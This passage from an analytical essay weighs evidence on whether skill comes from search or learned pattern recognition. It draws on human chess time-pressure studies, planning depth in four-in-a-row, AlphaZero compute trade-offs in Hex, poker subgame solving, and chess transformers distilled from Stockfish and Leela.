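In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst counted errors directly. They compared rapid and blindfold games from six editions of a Monaco tournament for top grandmasters with classical games between the same players. The rapid games averaged under 30 seconds a move, the blindfold games about the same, and the classical games about three minutes. They checked the moves with a strong chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if it scored at least 1.5 pawns below the program's own choice.

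The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. At 40 moves per game, each player would blunder about once every five classical games, or once every three or four rapid ones. The difference between classical and rapid play was statistically significant, and the pattern held when the count included only errors of more than 3, 6 or 9 pawns. Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

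Gobet thought the same figures could equally support recognition. Players had less than a sixth of the time, yet their blunders rose by only 36.5%, or 0.183 percentage points as a share of all moves. If search were the key to their skill, and they examined positions in proportion to their thinking time, he would have expected a bigger increase. This argument is weak because it assumes that examining far fewer positions would cause many more blunders. Engines examine positions roughly in proportion to their time, and they also play only somewhat worse with a sixth of it.

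He also objected that the program detected only gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players arguably lose more games to accumulated small errors. This is a good objection, but it also weakens his own reading, because hurrying may have greatly increased the small errors, which nobody counted. The statistical test also treated blunders as independent, although one blunder may unsettle a player and lead to another.

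A more serious problem is that both theories predict more blunders in faster games, because extra time lets a player both look further ahead and recognise more patterns. Gobet had already built a computer model called SEARCH that does both. When he gave it 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, it found 85% of the moves it considered while looking ahead by recognising chunks and larger structures developed from them. It found the rest using general heuristics. In a system like this, having less time reduces both recognition and search. Gobet acknowledged that judging whether 36.5% was a large increase would require a quantitative prediction, or at least a blunder rate for weaker players.

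### Why blitz ratings can hide the benefit of time

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reasoned that blitz leaves little opportunity for search, so blitz results should correlate highly with ordinary ratings if fast processes such as recognition account for much of chess skill. He found high correlations in three samples of blitz tournaments. Performance with under 5% of the normal time accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns still thought that search was "undoubtedly important".

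The flaw is that in blitz both players lose time. Since ratings are relative, the rank order can survive even if everyone plays much worse. Take three invented players:

| Player | Serious errors per 100 moves, slow games | Serious errors per 100 moves, blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 12 |
| Carla | 8 | 24 |

All three players make three times as many errors in blitz as in slow games, but ratings can hide this because they are relative, while an error count is absolute. Suppose that results depend only on the ratio of the two players' error rates. Anna then scores exactly as well against Ben in blitz as in slow games, and the same holds for every other pair, so blitz ratings match ordinary ratings perfectly. If Anna had five minutes and Ben had two hours, however, she would make 6 errors to his 4 and become the weaker player.

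The engine experiments avoided this problem by giving extra time to only one side. Kasparov's matches also avoided it, because he had to divide his attention between the boards and his opponents did not. The inference from those matches may have other flaws, but they were a better test of how time affects play than a blitz tournament.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, asked whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak ones do. If so, having less time should favour the stronger player. They examined games at different speeds on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill predicted the result less well when players had less time. They concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

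This is compatible with a correlation of 0.9, because the better player can remain the favourite while winning less often. Burns also predicted and found some levelling, though less among stronger players. But levelling doesn't have to come from a loss of search. If haste adds eight careless slips per 100 moves to everyone's play, Anna's errors go from 2 to 10 and Ben's from 4 to 12. Ben then makes only 20% more errors than Anna instead of twice as many, even if neither of them ever looked ahead.

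In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to judge the moves people played in two positions that came up thousands of times in online games. In one position, Stockfish chose the same move whether it searched to depth 1 or depth 15. In the other, the deeper search found a different move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The games ranged from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move.

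In the first position, players with more time did not find better moves. In the second they did, until the improvement levelled off. Weaker players improved a great deal, and stronger players improved less because they already played good moves in the fastest games. So the benefit of extra time depended on the position and on how much room the players had to improve. These results cover only two positions, and players choose which speed to play at, so the slower games may have attracted different people.

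### Searching in a hurry

The argument from blitz also depends on players having no time to search. Five minutes for 40 moves is an average of 7.5 seconds a move, but players don't have to divide the time evenly. Someone who plays 30 of the moves in two seconds each has 24 seconds for each of the other ten. In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), Chang and Lane found that players make most moves very quickly and spend considerable time on the important ones, and that stronger players calculate more, and more accurately, than weaker ones. In *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (2018), they suggested that the same was probably true of simultaneous displays, which would also weaken the argument from Kasparov's matches.

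Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues found that people think longer in positions where extra computation is more valuable (*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, 2025). A cut in the average time per move therefore overstates the cut in useful search, because players can save time on moves that needed little thought.

Recognition still matters. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, and found that skill affected how well they judged them. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that when players had complex positions to solve, stronger players searched deeper, faster and more extensively. Strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as earlier studies had reported, perhaps because the positions in those studies did not require much search. When limited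 to ten seconds, players behaved as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players switch methods to suit the task, so performance under a tight limit is a poor guide to how the same people choose moves when they have longer.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to estimate how far ahead people look from the moves they choose. They used a game simpler than chess, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. (Other researchers later compared language models with these players.)

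Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns of pieces and weighting each one. It then builds a tree of possible moves and replies, extending whichever line currently scores best and discarding moves with low scores. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the tree.

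Planning depth is therefore inferred from a model, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model. The evidence for the model is fairly strong. It correctly predicted about 41% of the moves held out from fitting. The researchers also tested 22 alternatives, including versions with components removed, and found that predicting people's choices well required tree search. The squares the model visited during its search also correlated with the squares players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54 across ten people.

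Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, while the weights that players gave to patterns got slightly worse. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the deeper planning. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth again rose with experience, and the weights improved too.

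Better players were also better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition lets experts evaluate more positions per second and therefore plan further ahead, which fits Gobet and Simon's view that recognition makes search possible. Gobet and Waters (2023) noted in *Searching for answers* that the game was relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expected knowledge of patterns to account for more of an expert's advantage in chess than in this game, because useful patterns are harder to discover in chess.

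They also ran a time-pressure experiment, in which 30 people played computer opponents with 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Planning depth rose with the time limit, but playing strength did not. The estimated effect was a loss of 2 Elo per extra second, with a standard error of 1.6, so the top of the 95% confidence interval is a gain of about 17 Elo from quadrupling the time. If the model is right, these people searched deeper with more time and still had a flat returns curve. The researchers suggest that players may have overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. But their estimates of both planning depth and overlooked patterns come from the same fitted model, so the explanation still needs an independent test.

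## AlphaZero at Hex: trading training compute for search during play

In AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, the trained network and the tree search are separate pieces of software. An experimenter can therefore train the network for longer or enlarge the search while leaving the other unchanged. Nobody can give a human chess player more search while holding their pattern recognition fixed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied both training and search in the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder by adding rows and columns.

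### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero combines a policy network and a value network in a single network with two outputs. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree of positions, usually adding one position per cycle:

1. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree, taking the highest-scoring move at each step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
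2. It adds that position and runs the network on it once, which gives a value for the position and probabilities for the moves that could follow.
3. It passes the value back up the path, updating the visit count and average value of every move on the way. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value flips at each level.

In the usual version, the score in step 1 is

average value + *c* × policy probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

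The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Here is an invented position with 16 visits so far and *c* = 1. Values range from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
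| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The search tries B next. If the new position has a value of 0.35 for the player choosing, B's average falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and its visit count rises to 4. When the budget runs out, the program either plays the most-visited move or picks one at random, favoring moves with more visits.

In training, the program plays against itself. The visit counts at the end of a search are usually a better guide to the right move than the network's initial probabilities, so training adjusts the network to predict the visit counts and the winner of the game. The better network then guides better searches, which train it further. Training therefore repeatedly distills search into the network, and most of the training compute in these experiments is used for search done in advance. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained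 AlphaZero programs at two other games and ran the network about 2,000 times for every pass that adjusted it.

### Two hundred networks on seven boards

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest had one layer of one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other to work out their Elo ratings.

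Elo ratings are only relative, so Jones set the scale by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, an older Hex program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Weaker players have negative ratings, down to about −2,000 for random play on the largest board. The best trained programs won about half their games against MoHex, so they played more or less perfectly.

At first Jones fixed the search at 64 positions per move and varied only the training. The best rating achieved with a given amount of training compute stayed near random play at low compute, then climbed by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, then levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. This is not a returns curve in the sense used so far, because each point belongs to a differently trained network.

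Jones measured the returns to search by taking fixed snapshots for the 9-by-9 board and varying the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Larger searches substantially improved play, and each snapshot's rating followed a sigmoid, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off.

As with AlphaGo Zero, the gains can't show that the network itself searches, since all the extra compute went into the programmed tree search. The closest thing to a measurement of the network by itself is the start of each curve, where the search is down to a single position and the program has little to go on except the policy. (Chess networks trained to copy the results of a search can play strongly with no tree search at all.)

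### The exchange rate

Jones then asked how much of one kind of compute could replace the other. For a given playing strength on the 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in inference-time compute, until the search was down to one position. Since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.18, this amounts to

(training compute)^1.18 × (inference-time compute per move) = a constant for each level of strength

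Suppose a network has to search 450 positions per move to reach some level of play. A network of the same size with ten times the training would need to search 30, and one with a hundred times the training would need to search 2. Training it further could only reduce the search from 2 positions to 1.

Extra training reduces total compute only if the program plays enough moves. Running a Hex network with two layers of 512 neurons once takes about 500,000 arithmetic operations. If the original training took 10^15 operations (an invented figure, but roughly the right size), training for ten times as long takes another 9 × 10^15. Evaluating 30 positions per move instead of 450 saves about 2.1 × 10^8 operations per move, so the savings equal the extra training after about 43 million moves.

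Jones expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search during play only has to deal with one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Hubinger and colleagues built the same asymmetry into their toy model.

The exchange rate doesn't show how training replaces search. Ten times as much training might improve the network's heuristics for judging a position, or it might train its layers to do a little look-ahead. Either would let the program play as well with fewer cycles of tree search, and Jones's measurements are consistent with both.

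The trade-off also means that two programs can play equally well but gain very different amounts from further search. A lightly trained network might need to search 450 positions per move and be near the top of its sigmoid, while a heavily trained one gets the same results from 2 positions and has yet to reach the steep part. Doubling the budget would then help the second program much more, even though both use the same search algorithm. At perfect play, every program's curve must be flat. In the extreme case of a perfect value network, looking one move ahead is enough to find the optimal move, as Brown points out in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*.

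### The player with the highest random number

Jones noticed that, in the range where performance was rising, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a toy model that gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

The derivation is short. Let one player draw *m* numbers and the other *n*, all from the same continuous distribution. Each of the *m* + *n* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and *m* of them belong to the first player, so

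P(first player wins) = *m* / (*m* + *n*)

If *m* = 2*n*, the first player wins 2/3 of the games. With ten times the compute, the first player wins 10/11 of them (91%), a lead of 400 Elo. The toy model therefore gives a straight line when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising 400 points for every tenfold increase without levelling off.

Jones suggested that Hex might reduce to something similar, with each program holding a pool of strategies proportional to its compute and the better strategy winning, but thought that on this evidence the match could only count as serendipity. It's also not exact. A slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase means that doubling the compute wins 70% of games. And this is the slope for training compute, which is the wrong kind for a question about search during play. The exchange rate gives a way to convert it: if a tenfold increase in training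 is worth 500 Elo and also worth a fifteenfold increase in search, then a tenfold increase in search is worth about 425 Elo. That is 128 Elo per doubling, or a score of 68%, which happens to be closer to the toy model. (This assumes that whoever is playing can pick the best available network for each budget, so it isn't the slope of any single snapshot's sigmoid.)

So a player who draws numbers at random improves with compute at nearly the same rate as a program that runs a sophisticated tree search. The random player doesn't look ahead or use one draw to guide the next. It arguably still searches in a minimal way, because it generates many options and only the best one counts. But it doesn't have to work out which option is best, since the highest number wins automatically. Language models that make repeated attempts at a problem also need something to pick out the good attempt.

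The same slope can also arise without any choice among options. Suppose two players make fatal mistakes at random moments, at rates inversely proportional to their compute, and the first to make one loses. A player with twice its opponent's compute makes mistakes half as often, so the opponent makes the first mistake in two thirds of the games, and the player with more compute again wins two thirds of them. A program could behave like this by refining one estimate for longer, without comparing two moves. The slope is therefore not enough to infer tree search, because both this program and the one that draws random numbers produce it without searching a tree.

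### The same algorithm with other slopes

Jones wanted to know whether the two-thirds pattern held in other games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs at Connect Four and Pentago and found that it didn't. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. Neumann and Gros converted Elo into a measure of strength that is proportional to compute raised to the power α, where α is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. A player with *k* times as much compute then has an expected score of 1 / (1 + *k*^(−α)).

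| | Elo per tenfold increase | α | Expected score with double the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest random number | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Hex, training compute | 500 | about 1.3 | 70% |
| Hex, search during play (implied) | 425 | about 1.1 | 68% |
| Connect Four, training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Pentago, training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |

All the rows except the top one come from programs that run Monte Carlo tree search, yet the slope for Hex is more than twice the slope for the other two games. Neumann and Gros did not know why, but they suggested that the difference might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width. The slope evidently depends on things other than the algorithm.

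The overall shape of a curve is not much better as evidence of search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) fits one formula, a chain of power laws joined by smooth bends, to results from vision, language, robotics, games and other areas, with training or inference compute among the quantities on the horizontal axis. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve. It is useful for forecasting because it extrapolates well with only a few bends, but a good fit can hardly show which systems search when the formula fits such different ones.

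Neumann and Gros also tested inference-time compute by giving fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes the same amount of computation for each move. A small network needs less computation per position, so it could examine up to a hundred times as many positions as the largest. Larger networks still won up to a certain size, so their better evaluations helped more than the extra search. Beyond that size the trend stopped, because the largest networks could examine only a handful of positions. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger networks. The best balance between network size and search thus depends on how much compute a program has for each move.

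Their later work suggests that some of these regularities come from the games themselves. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros counted how often each board position came up in AlphaZero's games. The counts followed Zipf's law, in which frequency falls off as a power of rank, so a few positions are very common and most are rare. Random play produced much the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the branching of the game tree rather than the players' skill. The networks learned the common positions best, and larger networks also learned less common ones. When the researchers changed how randomly moves were chosen, both the frequencies of positions and the rate at which strength grew with network size changed.

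In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size for a while and then fell, even though every program searched 300 steps per move. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often. The larger networks got better at these unimportant positions and worse at the early ones that matter. The decline came from what the networks had learned rather than from the search, though the falling curve alone could not distinguish the two.

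### Search and model size in poker

The trade favours search much more strongly in poker. Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in an interview for No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. His group's programs grouped similar hands into "buckets" and worked out one strategy per bucket in advance, so the number of buckets was comparable to a model's size. Over three years he increased the scale about a hundredfold, but the program lost a match against professionals in 2015. It had trained for about two months on a thousand processors and then acted instantly, while the humans stopped to think about difficult hands. Brown analysed the effect of adding search during play and found that it improved the program as much as making the model about 100,000 times larger.

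His later lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), credit their poker scaling chart to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). That paper measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to the best possible opponent than a perfect strategy would, so lower is better. The unit is thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. The results below are for three simplified games, and the search uses one of the paper's strongest methods.

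| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, adding search was worth roughly a 100- to 150-fold increase in buckets. In the turn game, it was worth far more than the hundredfold range that Brown and Sandholm tested. Each tenfold increase in buckets cut exploitability in that game by about 29% on average. If that continued, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets, which is close to Brown's figure. But this estimate requires extrapolating over three orders of magnitude beyond the largest model tested, and the flop games give a figure around a thousand times smaller. The tests also compared search with no search,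 so they don't show how the benefit grows with thinking time.

Brown and Sandholm also tested a simpler search, which assumes that both players have followed the precomputed strategy up to that point in the hand. It lowered exploitability in eight of nine tests, often by a lot. In the ninth, the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8.

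## Chess networks trained to copy the results of search

In Jones's Hex experiments, a program with more training needed less search to reach the same strength. Some chess programs need no tree search at all to play strongly, because their networks learned from the results of earlier searches. Extra thinking time does not improve their play. Their flat returns curves are no evidence that they run on learned heuristics, although they look like the clearest case of a system that does.

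### How a search becomes training data

Distillation, or training a network to reproduce a search's results, is only worthwhile if the search plays better than the network alone, and it usually plays much better. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a rating of 3,055 at Go for the raw AlphaGo Zero network and 5,185 for the program with five seconds of tree search per move. The paper describes the search as a "policy improvement operator", which takes the network's first choice of move and returns a better one.

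Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that AlphaZero's training minimises. In each position of a self-play game, the network outputs a probability *p*(*a*) for every move *a* and an estimate *v* of the result. The search returns π(*a*), a target probability for each move based on how often the search visited it, and the game eventually ends with a result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

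(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search finds that the first move loses a piece and divides its visits 20%, 75% and 5%. The second part of the loss is then 1.12. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares, so training shifts probability from the first move to the second. When a similar position comes up, the network will favour the second move before any search.

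Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tested how well a network can learn to copy a search this way. They trained a Hex network on visit shares from searches of 10,000 simulations. Without any search of its own, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. That search was a basic one that judged positions by playing them out at random, so it was easier to match than a chess engine. They also trained a network on a simpler target, the move that the search finally chose. It predicted the search's move about as well as the network trained on visit shares, but was some 50 Elo weaker. Anthony and colleagues attributed the difference to visit shares penalising a network less for confusing two moves of similar strength.

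A new search guided by the trained network won 97% of its games against the old search. Doubling the old search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

### Fifteen billion evaluations from Stockfish

The teacher can also be an engine separate from the network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years if run one at a time.

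Ruoss and colleagues published the data as ChessBench and trained transformers on it. The largest has 16 layers and 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a position and a candidate move, it predicts which of 128 bands between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

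In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, this player earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. It had a little help from search in overwhelmingly won positions, where it tended to switch from one winning plan to another. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish searched to check them and picked one. The player had to reach those positions without that help.

### Strength with and without tree search

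Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. One version played the policy's most probable move, one evaluated every legal move and played the one it rated highest, and one ran a tree search with 400 simulations.

| Network | Policy's top move | Best value after one move | Tree search, 400 simulations |
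|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | – | 2,299 | – |

Stockfish scored 2,711 with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same time it had as the teacher. The student scored about 400 points lower, although it matched Leela's raw policy.

The 270-million-parameter network, which plays without tree search, has a Lichess rating of 2,895. That rating can't be compared with the 2,858 that Leela with search received in the tournament, because the two come from different groups of players. The researchers anchored the tournament's scale to the network's separate Lichess rating against bots, which was 2,299. On that scale Leela with search was 559 points ahead, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against the network.

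Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, so the network avoids endings it plays badly, while bots play on. People and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. I would add that blitz favors the network against people, because more time would improve their play but not the network's. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that nobody had tested any of these networks at classical time controls, and they prefer the term "master" to "grandmaster".

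Even the ranking of the networks can change with their opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated Ruoss and colleagues' networks against Stockfish and got 2,403 for the one with 9 million parameters, 2,584 for the one with 136 million and 2,505 for the one with 270 million, although the largest network was the strongest in the original tournament.

Newer networks have improved on these results. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. On a rating scale tied to the same 2,299, their network reached 2,374 when it played its policy's top move and 2,466 when it chose moves by comparing values. The policy player used about a fifty-sixth as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' largest player. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level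 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network called BT4, using one forward pass per move, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100.

Copying a search may not be the best way to prepare for playing without one. A sacrifice that is right for a player who will calculate the follow-up can be a mistake for one who won't. Miłosz and colleagues therefore took a released Leela network and trained it further by self-play with no tree search. Their best version gained about 17 Elo (±8), though some of that is probably luck because it was the best of many versions. Either the mismatch weakens play only slightly, or their short training run wasn't enough to remove it.

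They also trained a copy directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles it had never seen rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 258 Elo in actual play. A puzzle score is therefore a poor substitute for a rating. Ruoss and colleagues' largest player solved 95.4% of their puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger in the tournament.

### Why the curve has to be flat

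A policy network's forward pass takes a few milliseconds whether the time limit is a second or an hour per move, and running it again on the same position produces the same probabilities. A plot of its performance against thinking time is therefore a horizontal line.

The line would be flat whether the layers followed several candidate moves for three plies each or only matched patterns. A flat curve therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the curve doesn't change the odds of search. This differs from the flat curves of chess engines near their ceiling, which were weak evidence about search.

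The only way to spend more compute on a move is to have an outside program run the network repeatedly. Leela's three versions in the tournament ran the network about 1, 30 and 400 times per move, and their strength was 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858 respectively. As with AlphaGo Zero, that rise is evidence about the procedure the programmers wrote, and it isn't evidence about whether the network's layers carry out a search.

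One could instead build a deeper network. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer might carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so more layers would allow a longer search. They trained small networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%, respectively. Depth clearly matters up to a point, although the dip at 4 layers suggests that single training runs are noisy. But each depth is a separately trained network, so these results don't show how one network improves with more inference-time compute. A rise in accuracy with depth also wouldn't point to search in particular, because heuristics that build on one another also need several layers.

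### A search one move deep

The player that earned 2,895 predicts the outcome of every legal move and plays the best one. This is a search one ply deep, so "searchless", the usual word for these players, isn't quite accurate for it. Researchers disagree about whether to call it search. Ruoss and colleagues list their own players as having no explicit search, while *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which tests players of the same design, lists them as searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) also describes choosing moves by value as emulating a search of depth 1.

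Ordinary code around the network lists the legal moves and compares the network's scores for them. The network needs that list. When Ruoss and colleagues let it pick from all 1,968 moves in their encoding, the move it scored highest was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. Training had never shown it an illegal move, so its scores for illegal moves were meaningless. The network contributes only the evaluation of each option, which could be a heuristic even though the player as a whole searches.

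Comparing moves may account for some of these networks' strength. In a side experiment with small networks, Ruoss and colleagues trained one to name Stockfish's best move directly and another to evaluate moves. With equal amounts of data, the player that compared moves was about 250 Elo stronger. They suspect that much of this difference comes from the training data, since a network that sees only the best moves learns nothing about bad ones. Networks trained on visit shares learn about several moves at once, and comparing moves gives them a smaller advantage, 126 Elo for Leela in the tournament and 92 for Monroe and colleagues' network. A policy player reached 2,374 without comparing moves outside its single pass, so strong play doesn't depend on the one-ply search.

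### What the network could be retrieving

Such a network does not retrieve its moves by looking up stored answers. Chess games leave known positions within a few moves. Only 1.33% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzle positions appear in their training data, so a table of memorised positions would fail almost every puzzle. The overlap was 14.7% for positions from ordinary games, and most of those shared positions came from very early in the game.

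But a heuristic doesn't need stored positions. A beginner learns to count nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. By recalling these values, the beginner can score a position that has never occurred in any game, without considering a single move. A network can likewise handle new positions well by applying an enormous number of rules stored in its weights during training. Success on new positions therefore rules out memorised answers but not learned heuristics.

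Ruoss and colleagues go further and say that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm can be distilled into a transformer. Their results show only that the network approximates the algorithm's outputs. It could do this without running a version of the algorithm, just as someone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* without adding them up. The network is certainly not repeating Stockfish's steps, because Stockfish examines many positions in sequence and the network has only 16 layers.

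That leaves two interpretations of what distillation produces. The first is that the search happened during training and the network amortizes it, meaning that it reuses the results of past searches in all its later moves. The second is that the network learned only heuristics that approximate the results of a search. Both can be true, since the first can be a claim about where the knowledge came from and the second is a claim about its form. They conflict only if amortizing a search means that the network acquired a general procedure for working out consequences.

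### Unusual positions

If the network has a general procedure, that procedure should also work in strange positions, because the pieces still move in the same way. The network should find short tactics about as easily there as in normal positions, and it should make more mistakes the further ahead it has to look. If it has only heuristics, its play should depend mostly on familiarity, getting worse as positions depart from the training games, even when the winning line is short. It should also go wrong when one detail spoils a familiar pattern.

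Mistakes increase with the length of the checkmate. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela's network on forced checkmates, with the network choosing each move in one forward pass. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the forced mate.

| Moves to mate | Solved | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | – |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
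| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to make a mistake, so some decline in accuracy is inevitable. The last column roughly corrects for this. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move, so dividing the accuracy on mates in five (58.0%) by the accuracy on mates in four (77.2%) estimates how often the network finds that first move. This estimate falls to 75%, so the first move does get harder to find as the mate gets longer. A procedure with limited depth would produce this pattern, but so would heuristics, if distant mates have fainter signs and fewer training examples.

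Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested unfamiliarity more directly. They trained their own 270-million-parameter network to name Stockfish's best move, after removing every position with extra pieces (a third queen, say) or with two bishops on the same colour. On puzzles of the kinds they had removed, the network solved 54.7%, against 58.8% for ordinary puzzles. This small drop suits the idea of a general procedure. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. (White is so far ahead on these boards that many other moves must also win, so the 2% may make the network look worse than it is.)

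They then had the network play whole games of Chess960, in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order, against Stockfish's five weakest skill levels (0 to 4). The network ranked between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, a fall of about 240 Elo relative to the engines. Against opponents on Lichess its rating did not fall, at 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. This favours the heuristic reading.

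Heuristics can also beat search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and evaluated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A Leela-style network, in a single evaluation with no search, gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its move probability on the only move that preserved the draw.

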